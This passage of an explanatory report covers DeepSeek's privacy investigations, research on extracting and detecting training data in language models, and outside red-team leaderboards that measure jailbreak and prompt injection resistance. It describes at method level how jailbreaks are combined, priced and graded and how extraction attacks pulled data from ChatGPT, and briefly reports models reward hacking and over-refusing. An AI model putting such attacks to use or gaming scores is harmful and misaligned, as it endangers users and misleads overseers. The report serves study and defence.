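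DeepSeek said it used the company's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC replied that it didn't need users' prompts for this, and DeepSeek stopped sending them in April. Neither NowSecure nor SecurityScorecard had reported seeing prompts being sent to the company. It isn't clear whether the app or DeepSeek's own servers passed them on, and if the servers did, no test on a phone could have detected it.

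The investigators learned much of this from DeepSeek. The company submitted documents on its overseas transfers during the inquiry, a PIPC official said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The inspection also established that DeepSeek was training its models on users' prompts and had given users no way to opt out. DeepSeek added an opt-out on March 17. An outsider could have noticed that the option was missing but could only have guessed that DeepSeek was using prompts for training.

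The PIPC had an unusually good basis for comparison because, as Asia Business Daily reported, it had spent about five months the year before inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The PIPC official said that other services such as ChatGPT also transfer data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get permission. This charge is narrower than the one made in much of the press coverage.

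The PIPC's estimate, reported by Radio Free Asia, that DeepSeek may have improperly transferred the information of around 1.5 million users is probably much too high. The app had about 50,000 daily users during its month in South Korea, and 50,000 multiplied by 30 days is 1.5 million, so the estimate seems to count someone who used the app every day as 30 users.

The PIPC's recommendations also show which problems it considered clear violations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* explains that the commission issues "correction recommendations" for clear violations and "improvement recommendations" where the violation is uncertain. It recommended corrections to the overseas transfers and the privacy policy, but only improvements to the security of DeepSeek's systems. The security weaknesses that dominated the app studies therefore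 carried less legal weight than the undisclosed transfers.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek similar questions and learned much less. DeepSeek replied in January 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was no longer in Italian app stores but the website still worked, which anyone in Italy could have checked. The day after DeepSeek replied, the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data. Such a ban can protect people, but it doesn't make a company open its records. Christakis and Raj report that the ban was still in force a year later.

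Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the commission has ordered a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek could expect serious consequences if it refused to cooperate in Korea. In Europe, it apparently decided it could do without formal access to one national market.

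European law allows transfers of personal data to a country like China only with adequate safeguards. Berlin's data-protection commissioner said DeepSeek, which had the burden of proof, had provided no "convincing evidence" of them. In June 2025, the commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany, but neither did. Christakis argues that the transfer rules don't apply when users send data directly to a foreign company, although other duties, such as security, still do. Either way, the commissioner's conclusion rested on DeepSeek's lack of proof and did not establish that Chinese officials had read anyone's chats.

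The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis and had failed to notify the authority of the March 2023 leak. OpenAI had appealed the fine by January 2026. The appeal mainly bears on whether OpenAI broke the law, and its outcome won't change the fact that OpenAI used personal data for training.

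Even an authority with legal powers can find deletion hard to confirm. The PIPC told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had already sent to Volcano. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek relaunched its app in Korea on April 28, 2025, after accepting the commission's recommendations only in part. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the company had 60 days to report on its progress and that a PIPC official promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025, when the PIPC presented it in a competition for good public administration. Documents could show that DeepSeek requested the deletion and that Volcano confirmed it, but somebody would have to examine Volcano's storage and backups to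 know that no copy survived.

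## Can tests of a model show whose data it was trained on?

Erasing a chat from a provider's storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the training text better. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar and common facts, but it can also learn particular passages well enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

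Memorisation is a data-protection problem because anyone who finds the right input can extract the memorised text. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study, added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When the researchers typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. Ordinary training was enough to cause this leak, since the model was too small to store the whole collection and the researchers had stopped training before it began to fit its training text at the expense of new text. Removing one passage from a model's weights is also less simple for a provider than deleting a row from a database.

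Outsiders can look for training data in a model by extraction or membership inference. Suppose a patient suspects that a provider trained a model on her chats. Extraction succeeds if a tester gets the model to output her words. For membership inference, she supplies a chat, and the test produces a statistic that suggests whether the chat was in the training data.

### Getting the text out

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each passage appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorise text that isn't widely copied online.

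ChatGPT was a harder target because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant instead of continuing a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found an attack that made it drop this behaviour, and recovered more than 10,000 different training passages for $200 in fees. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, and one reproduced a person's email signature with contact details. The attack was specific to that version of ChatGPT, but in a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) presented two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

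The 2023 team did not have ChatGPT's training data, so they needed another way to show that its outputs were copied. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted an output as copied only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with this text. Apart from direct quotations, new articles had shared at most 25 tokens with older web text by accident, and the team doubled this figure to be safe. Their count was too low, because when they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while their collection contained only 70.

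This check works only for text that has a public copy. If ChatGPT had printed a stranger's private chat, the researchers would have found no match and could not have counted it. Only the person who wrote the chat, or the provider, could have recognised it.

More recent work shows that models can memorise almost all of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly exact passages. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until they were jailbroken, but Gemini and Grok continued the text without a jailbreak.

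These percentages can't be used to rank the providers, because the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect stronger refusals rather than less memorisation. Another model was known to have memorised most of the books heavily, yet most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. A private chat probably appears only once in the training data, so it should usually be much harder to recover than a famous novel. The experiments date from August and September 2025. Providers have since replaced these models, though Ahmed and colleagues found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems that December.

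### Inferring membership from a statistic

Membership inference can in principle detect that a model was trained on a text even if the model never outputs it. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts each next token well. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so a low loss suggests that the provider used the text. It does not prove this, because some texts, such as "Mary had a little lamb", are easy for any decent English model to predict.

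The tester therefore needs a reference that shows how hard the text is for a model that has never seen it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, get one by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it. They record the loss each model gives the text, and then calculate a ratio for the model under test:

ratio = (probability of the observed loss if the text was in training) ÷ (probability of the observed loss if it was not)

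The tester chooses a threshold and flags every text whose ratio exceeds it. Raising the threshold lowers both the true-positive rate (the share of training texts flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of other texts flagged).

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, because a useless test can still have good average accuracy. On an image-recognition model, the simple loss test was right 60% of the time overall. Yet of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be training images, only 48% were. The test was good at identifying images the model had not been trained on, which doesn't help someone prove that a provider used their data.

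An outsider usually can't run even the simple test on a commercial model. The tester has to see the probability that the model assigns to each token of a supplied text, which is a form of gray-box access. Ahmed and colleagues could prompt the four models and read the replies, but couldn't see these probabilities. Using reference models is harder still, because the tester also has to imitate the provider's training method and pay for many training runs.

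### How well the tests work

Researchers can measure the accuracy of membership inference on open models whose training data is public. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They summarised the results by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Apart from computer code, no type of text produced an AUC above 0.6.

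Providers train large models on enormous collections of text and usually go through them about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Used and unused texts also overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that changing a few words of a training text could make the tests classify it as unused. This matters for privacy because a medical note with two words changed can reveal just as much about the patient.

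These tests may have failed because they were weak. Only one of the five used a reference model, and somebody else had trained it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test, for which the researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models. It clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. The test did better when the researchers trained a model on the same texts repeatedly. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

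Of the 1,000 texts the strong test was most confident were training texts, 713 were. Guessing would have found about 500, since half of all the texts were training texts. An accuser who relied on these results would have been wrong 29% of the time. Training the model again with the data in a different order could also flip the verdict on a given text.

The largest model in that study had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built around the openly documented OLMo 2 models, also found a best AUC of only 0.68 after carefully matching texts used in training with unused ones. Selected mathematical material was much easier to detect than anything else.

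Extraction and membership inference can also give different results for the same text. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their membership inference test had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Can a membership test prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a much stronger test would not prove that a provider used a text. An accuser has to show that the test result would have been very unlikely if the provider had not used the text, which requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if trained without it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and could rarely afford to repeat the training, so the test's false-positive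 rate is unknown.

Testers have tried to estimate how often a test wrongly identifies a text as training data by using texts the provider can't have used, such as articles published after it stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention new people and events, so a model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Duan and colleagues think this explains much of the success earlier studies reported in detecting training data. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the problem, but it works only for texts from that short period, and the provider's stated date may be wrong.

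An author might instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to her published book than to her unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and other pages about the books, but not on the books themselves, would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne. The test would then wrongly indicate that the provider had trained on the books. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it might have learned to do so from Wikipedia.

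This objection seems weaker for a private chat, since nobody reviews or quotes it. But the patient would still need comparable chats that the provider had never used, and the provider could dispute her choice of chats. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes such a dispute before a judge, in which the accused company undermines the accusation by showing that the auditor's test also flags many texts that are merely similar to its training data.

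### Planting a text in advance

The patient could avoid this dispute by preparing the comparison before training begins. She picks a code at random from a large set of candidates and types it into her chats. If the provider trains on them, the model may later find her code more predictable than the codes she didn't pick. Researchers call such a planted text a canary. *The Secret Sharer* measures the result by sorting all the candidates from most to least predictable and finding the rank of the planted one:

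exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted text)

In one experiment, the researchers planted a sentence containing the nine-digit number 281265017 in the model's training data. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the model ranked the planted one first. Its exposure was therefore log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the highest possible value. The model assigned the planted number about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by only one digit.

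Testers can also use exposure to work out how likely they would be to get such a result by luck. If the model never saw the planted number, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a rank at least this good is the rank divided by the number of candidates.

| Rank among a billion candidates | Exposure | Chance of doing this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
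| 10,000,000 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

This is the false-positive rate that an ordinary membership test lacks. Zhang and colleagues consider it sound if the tester chooses the planted text at random and planting it doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless code that nobody repeats should satisfy the second condition.

Exposure scores are comparable only when the number of candidates is the same. A four-digit code cannot score above 13.3, even if the model has memorised it perfectly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data for a later stage of training, makes the same point. It also notes that ranking can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the code.

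The method suits providers better than users. *The Secret Sharer* used it to test Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email. The patient would need token probabilities that a chatbot app doesn't show her. A low exposure also wouldn't show that her chats were left out of training, because the provider might have filtered out odd-looking codes and trained on the rest.

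### Other kinds of proof

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as proof. The owner publishes text with a hidden statistical preference for certain words, and later checks whether the model has learned it. They report that this can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but very few owners could supply that much of the text for a model trained on much of the web.

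The third kind of proof they accept is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. A news paragraph could continue in countless ways, so an exact match is almost impossible by luck, whereas continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing. An exact match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the provider could have got it from the owner's website, a pirated copy or a long quotation.

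Other researchers have tried to make proof possible without planting anything. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random strings that already occur in ordinary data, such as shortened web addresses. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format for comparison. This largely answers Zhang and colleagues' objection when the data contains such strings and other websites haven't copied them, but most private chats probably don't contain any.

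As with the breach predictions for companies, most flags can be false when few cases are real. If a provider used 100 of 10,000 texts, a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 5 used texts and 99 unused ones. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a guarantee that limits the share of false flags across a whole set of texts, instead of a guarantee for each text. That could help a publisher with a large archive, but it wouldn't tell an individual writer whether her own text was wrongly flagged.

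Membership inference is more reliable when the tester controls the training. A provider can train models with and without certain records and measure how detectable the difference is. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this kind of internal privacy audit from an outsider's accusation, which the provider has a strong incentive to contest.

### What a privacy score can mean

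A security firm could test a model with any of these methods and publish the result as a "privacy" score, but a good score can be misleading. Before Nasr and colleagues found their attack, ChatGPT looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model, because ordinary prompting recovered almost none of its training data. The attack made it output that data 150 times as often.

A common way to measure memorisation is to give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the next 50 tokens. Researchers tried this on ChatGPT with 1,000 long passages that they had already extracted from it. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, so the test missed nearly all the memorisation they knew about.

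Comparing scores across models is also risky. The same team found more than ten times as much memorised text in Falcon 7B's outputs as in Mistral 7B's, though both are open models of similar size. Some of the gap may be because their collection of web text resembled Falcon's training data more closely than Mistral's, but they doubted that this explained all of it.

A privacy score is therefore best read as the minimum a model leaks under the kind of attack tested. The score covers only what is in the model, not how long the provider keeps chats or which employees can read them. It also doesn't reliably show whether the provider trains on chats. A provider could train once on every user's chats and still score well, or score badly without training on any because its model had memorised Harry Potter.

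## How do outside firms test whether a model resists misuse and attack?

A model that leaks none of its training data may still help someone write malware or let a malicious web page take over a user's email. Outside firms test for these failures by attacking the model, usually with the same access as a paying customer, and several now publish the results as rankings.

The rankings cover up to three properties: resistance to jailbreaks attempted by users, resistance to prompt injection attacks against users, and over-refusal. Over-refusal is the rate at which a model turns down harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. A test that doesn't measure it gives the best score to a model that refuses everything.

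### The steps of a black-box test

The tester first chooses a threat: who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. That choice also determines which system to test. Someone worried about the public misusing a chatbot should test it with its filters on. A company planning to build its own product on a model may want to know how the model behaves without them.

Next, the tester writes the harmful tasks. For jailbreaks, these are requests the model should refuse. For prompt injection, each task pairs a legitimate job, such as summarising an inbox, with a hostile goal, such as forwarding a password. Ambiguous requests make the results unreliable, because a student might ask how a poison works, and a helpful answer wouldn't be a failure.

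The tester then combines the tasks with a set of attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, while a dynamic one changes in response to the model's replies. A dynamic attack requires more resources but is closer to how a determined person behaves. An attack can also consist of a single message (single-turn) or a whole conversation (multi-turn).

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report, prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a tester who allowed one attempt would measure about 6.7% for the same model, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

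A grader then decides which replies count as successes. This is hard because a model can apologise and then give the instructions anyway, or agree to help and provide nothing useful. Big tests produce too many replies for people to read, so testers usually have another model grade them, then check a sample themselves.

Finally, the tester turns the grades into a score, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks or attacked tasks that the grader judged successful. The tester can also count universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker can reuse them.

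### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that ranks leading models by how hard they are to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The attacker in these tests has ordinary access to the developer interface (API), wants help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and uses only static attacks.

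The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains, with radiological and nuclear threats counted as one domain. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half make the harmful intent clear. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the knowledge often has industrial or educational uses.

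As a baseline, the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Claude never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each complied at least once with one request, and Grok did so with 15.

The attacks combine techniques from a set of 67, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few developed by FAR.AI. Twenty-three of the 67 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

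Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests with four models would have taken over two million conversations, so the researchers tested in three rounds:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and advanced in any domain where it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests. One that worked on at least three-quarters of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

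The first round probably screened out few effective attacks, because an attack that succeeds on three-quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, bringing the totals to 448 and 249. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

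Many of Grok's 448 jailbreaks share the same techniques, although FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls them "distinct". Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates in their own cost estimates. The red-teamer's success rate is more informative than the number of jailbreaks. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, yet about 77% of them were universal against Grok, compared with 6% of the random attacks.

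Filters seem to explain part of the difference between models. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's API blocked all of them before Claude generated any text. The APIs for Gemini and Grok blocked most biology requests, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Other safeguards can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attack in chemistry and explosives even though OpenAI's API let through most requests in those domains.

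The leaderboard doesn't measure how much this protection hinders ordinary users, because the researchers sent no harmless requests. A provider could rank well by blocking every question about chemistry, including a teacher's.

The grader also affects the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply on whether it complied, whether it answered the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

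That miss rate matters because the threshold for counting an attack as universal is a score of 75%. If the misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify, while one that works on 85% of requests would score about 65% and fall short. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the red team checked 100 replies from each of two earlier models and found no successful jailbreaks, so this check could not measure how often the grader would miss one.

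Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. The labellers weren't weapons experts, and they looked for specific detail that sounded usable, so a recipe that was detailed but wrong could count as a success. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models much less competent. Even so, their results measure how often a model gives detailed help and don't establish how useful that help would be to an attacker.

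### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the costs of finding a universal jailbreak, which were about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over $14,200 for the other two. The researchers calculated the first two figures by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Their total spending works out to roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

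A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop when he finds it. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries attacks in random order. He tests each on eight requests and extends the test to 103 requests only if it works on at least half of them. His expected cost is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before a success × redundancy factor

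The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten copies of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

To take invented numbers, suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents and one attack in ten passes the short test. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack on average, which costs about 88 cents. If one attack in 50 is universal and the redundancy factor is 3, he can expect to spend about $131. The researchers' own estimates are:

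| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

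When no attack succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers replace it with a lower bound based on the "rule of three": if none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. An attacker would then need at least 333 attempts on average. The $14,200 is a minimum expected cost for this method of searching, not a price at which an attack on Claude or GPT is known to succeed. The formula uses each model's own price per attempt, so it is unclear why the bound is the same for all the models.

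FAR.AI advertises a gap of more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares Grok's $58 average with a bound from the second method. When the second method is used throughout, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the gaps are at least 87-fold and 36-fold. These are still very large, and the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

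FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result further. The $58 is the cost of developing a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, but the post describes it as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The post also gives $24 as the cost for cyberattacks on Grok, which is apparently another simple average, since the second method gives $206.

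All these costs cover only API fees. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the provider will close the account. But an attacker with the red-teamer's experience would probably need far fewer attempts.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It requires providers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably produce usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Providers may choose their own safeguards, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and training the model to put the provider's instructions above the user's.

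The case for this standard is that other large providers already use such defences in their products, so a failure points to insufficient effort rather than an unsolved scientific problem. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fall short of it. Newer models don't necessarily do better. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

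Passing is much weaker evidence. The standard leaves out dynamic attacks because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but Timm and colleagues think these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The tests also involve only chat, not agents that read email or browse the web, so they don't cover prompt injection. An attack that works on 60% of requests would not count as universal, even though an attacker could rephrase the requests that failed.

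### Two rankings launched in December 2026

Two rankings launched in early December 2026 cover some of what FAR.AI left out. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI security company Gray Swan, compares models on 17 criteria, including prompt injection. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the share of injections that succeeded within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% to 94.3% across models, and that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worst.

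Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results, at 2.3% and 2.5%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at 64.7%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at 94.3%. Nvidia had worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the 17 tests, but evidently didn't bias them in favour of its own model.

The tracker also measures "reward hacking", in which a model tries to get a good score on a task without doing it. Over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly, since a single failure in 25 would be 4%. Reward hacking matters to a business that gives a model real work, but it involves no attacker, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model resists jailbreaks.

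Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests they refuse and the share of harmless requests they answer, with more weight on refusals.

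Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score (2 × 100 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 67. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. The second model is more useful, but its greater usefulness could not have counted in its favor under FAR.AI's method.

Combining the two rates also hides information. Scale Labs, whose FORTRESS test underlies one of the index's components, reports a risk score and an over-refusal score separately. This is probably better for buyers, because a children's homework service and a chemical company would weigh the two errors differently.

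Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their providers' own services, which can include filters, but runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. This realistically reflects what an attacker can do, since anyone can download an open model and run it without filters. But it can understate the safety of an open model used inside a well-protected product.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, offensive hacking, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out privacy, where the right answer often depends on context, and doesn't yet test whether a model can be tricked into misusing its tools. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model resists prompt injection.

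The two rankings are less independent of each other than they look. Gray Swan is one of Artificial Analysis's partners, Nvidia helped with both rankings, and both use the same five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias.

### Leaderboards from security vendors

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, runs a free leaderboard that gives equal weight to single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco tests models without added filters, although some cloud services have filters that it can't switch off. Cisco rates a model "excellent" if it resists at least 85% of attacks and "poor" if it resists less than half.

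Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, give the underlying results for 15 commercial models, each of which faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and several hundred multi-turn attacks. A selection shows how much the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
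| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

On these figures, GPT-5.4 resisted 97% of single-turn and 75% of multi-turn attacks. The average is 86%, so it would rate as "excellent" on Cisco's scale even though a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning on and off. A business that switches reasoning off to save money or time may not realise how much resistance it is giving up.

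Nova 2 Lite's lower multi-turn rate must come from differences in the requests, the attacks or the counting, because extra messages can't make a model safer when the attacker is free to stop after one. Conley and Chang count about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so their multi-turn rate isn't the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded. They also deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, and did not recheck the original grading.

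*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. The general warning about long conversations therefore seems sound, even if the individual percentages are hard to interpret. Cisco also has a commercial interest in that warning. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Cisco's researchers arguing that protection has to "move outside the model" and notes that their findings feed into AI Defense, a Cisco product.

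F5, another security vendor, entered this market by buying the start-up CalypsoAI. F5's Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), described in *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025), accounts for how sophisticated an attack must be to succeed, so a model that falls to a simple request should score lower than one that falls only to an elaborate attack. This addresses a weakness of attack success rates, which treat both failures alike. A second measure, the Agentic Resistance Score, uses automated attackers that adapt over several steps. F5 publishes the scores and sells the attack software, F5 AI Red Team, for use on customers' own systems.

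F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* recently ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first, with a score of 98.00. Grok 4.7 was third with 93.31, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its high rank is surprising given FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5. The newer Grok may have better safeguards, or F5's broader mix of attacks may miss the weaknesses FAR.AI found in weapons and cyber.

A CASI score can also change while the model stays the same. CalypsoAI reported that average scores fell by 12.5% in one month after it added new attacks, including a type that disguises harmful requests as mathematics. Updating the attacks is sensible because providers learn to block old ones, but a lower score then doesn't show that a provider weakened its safeguards.

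The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, promotes a simpler system of letter grades. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes grades from A to F for more than 40 models, based on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The tests use more than 1,000 reliability prompts per model but only a little over 200 adversarial ones. The security tests include jailbreaks and prompt injection, while the privacy tests check whether the model leaks training data or asks users for personal information. The separate security grade is more useful to a buyer worried about attacks, since good documentation can raise the overall grade. The core grades are free, and Sima promised full test data for enterprise users.

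### DeepSeek and the US government's tests

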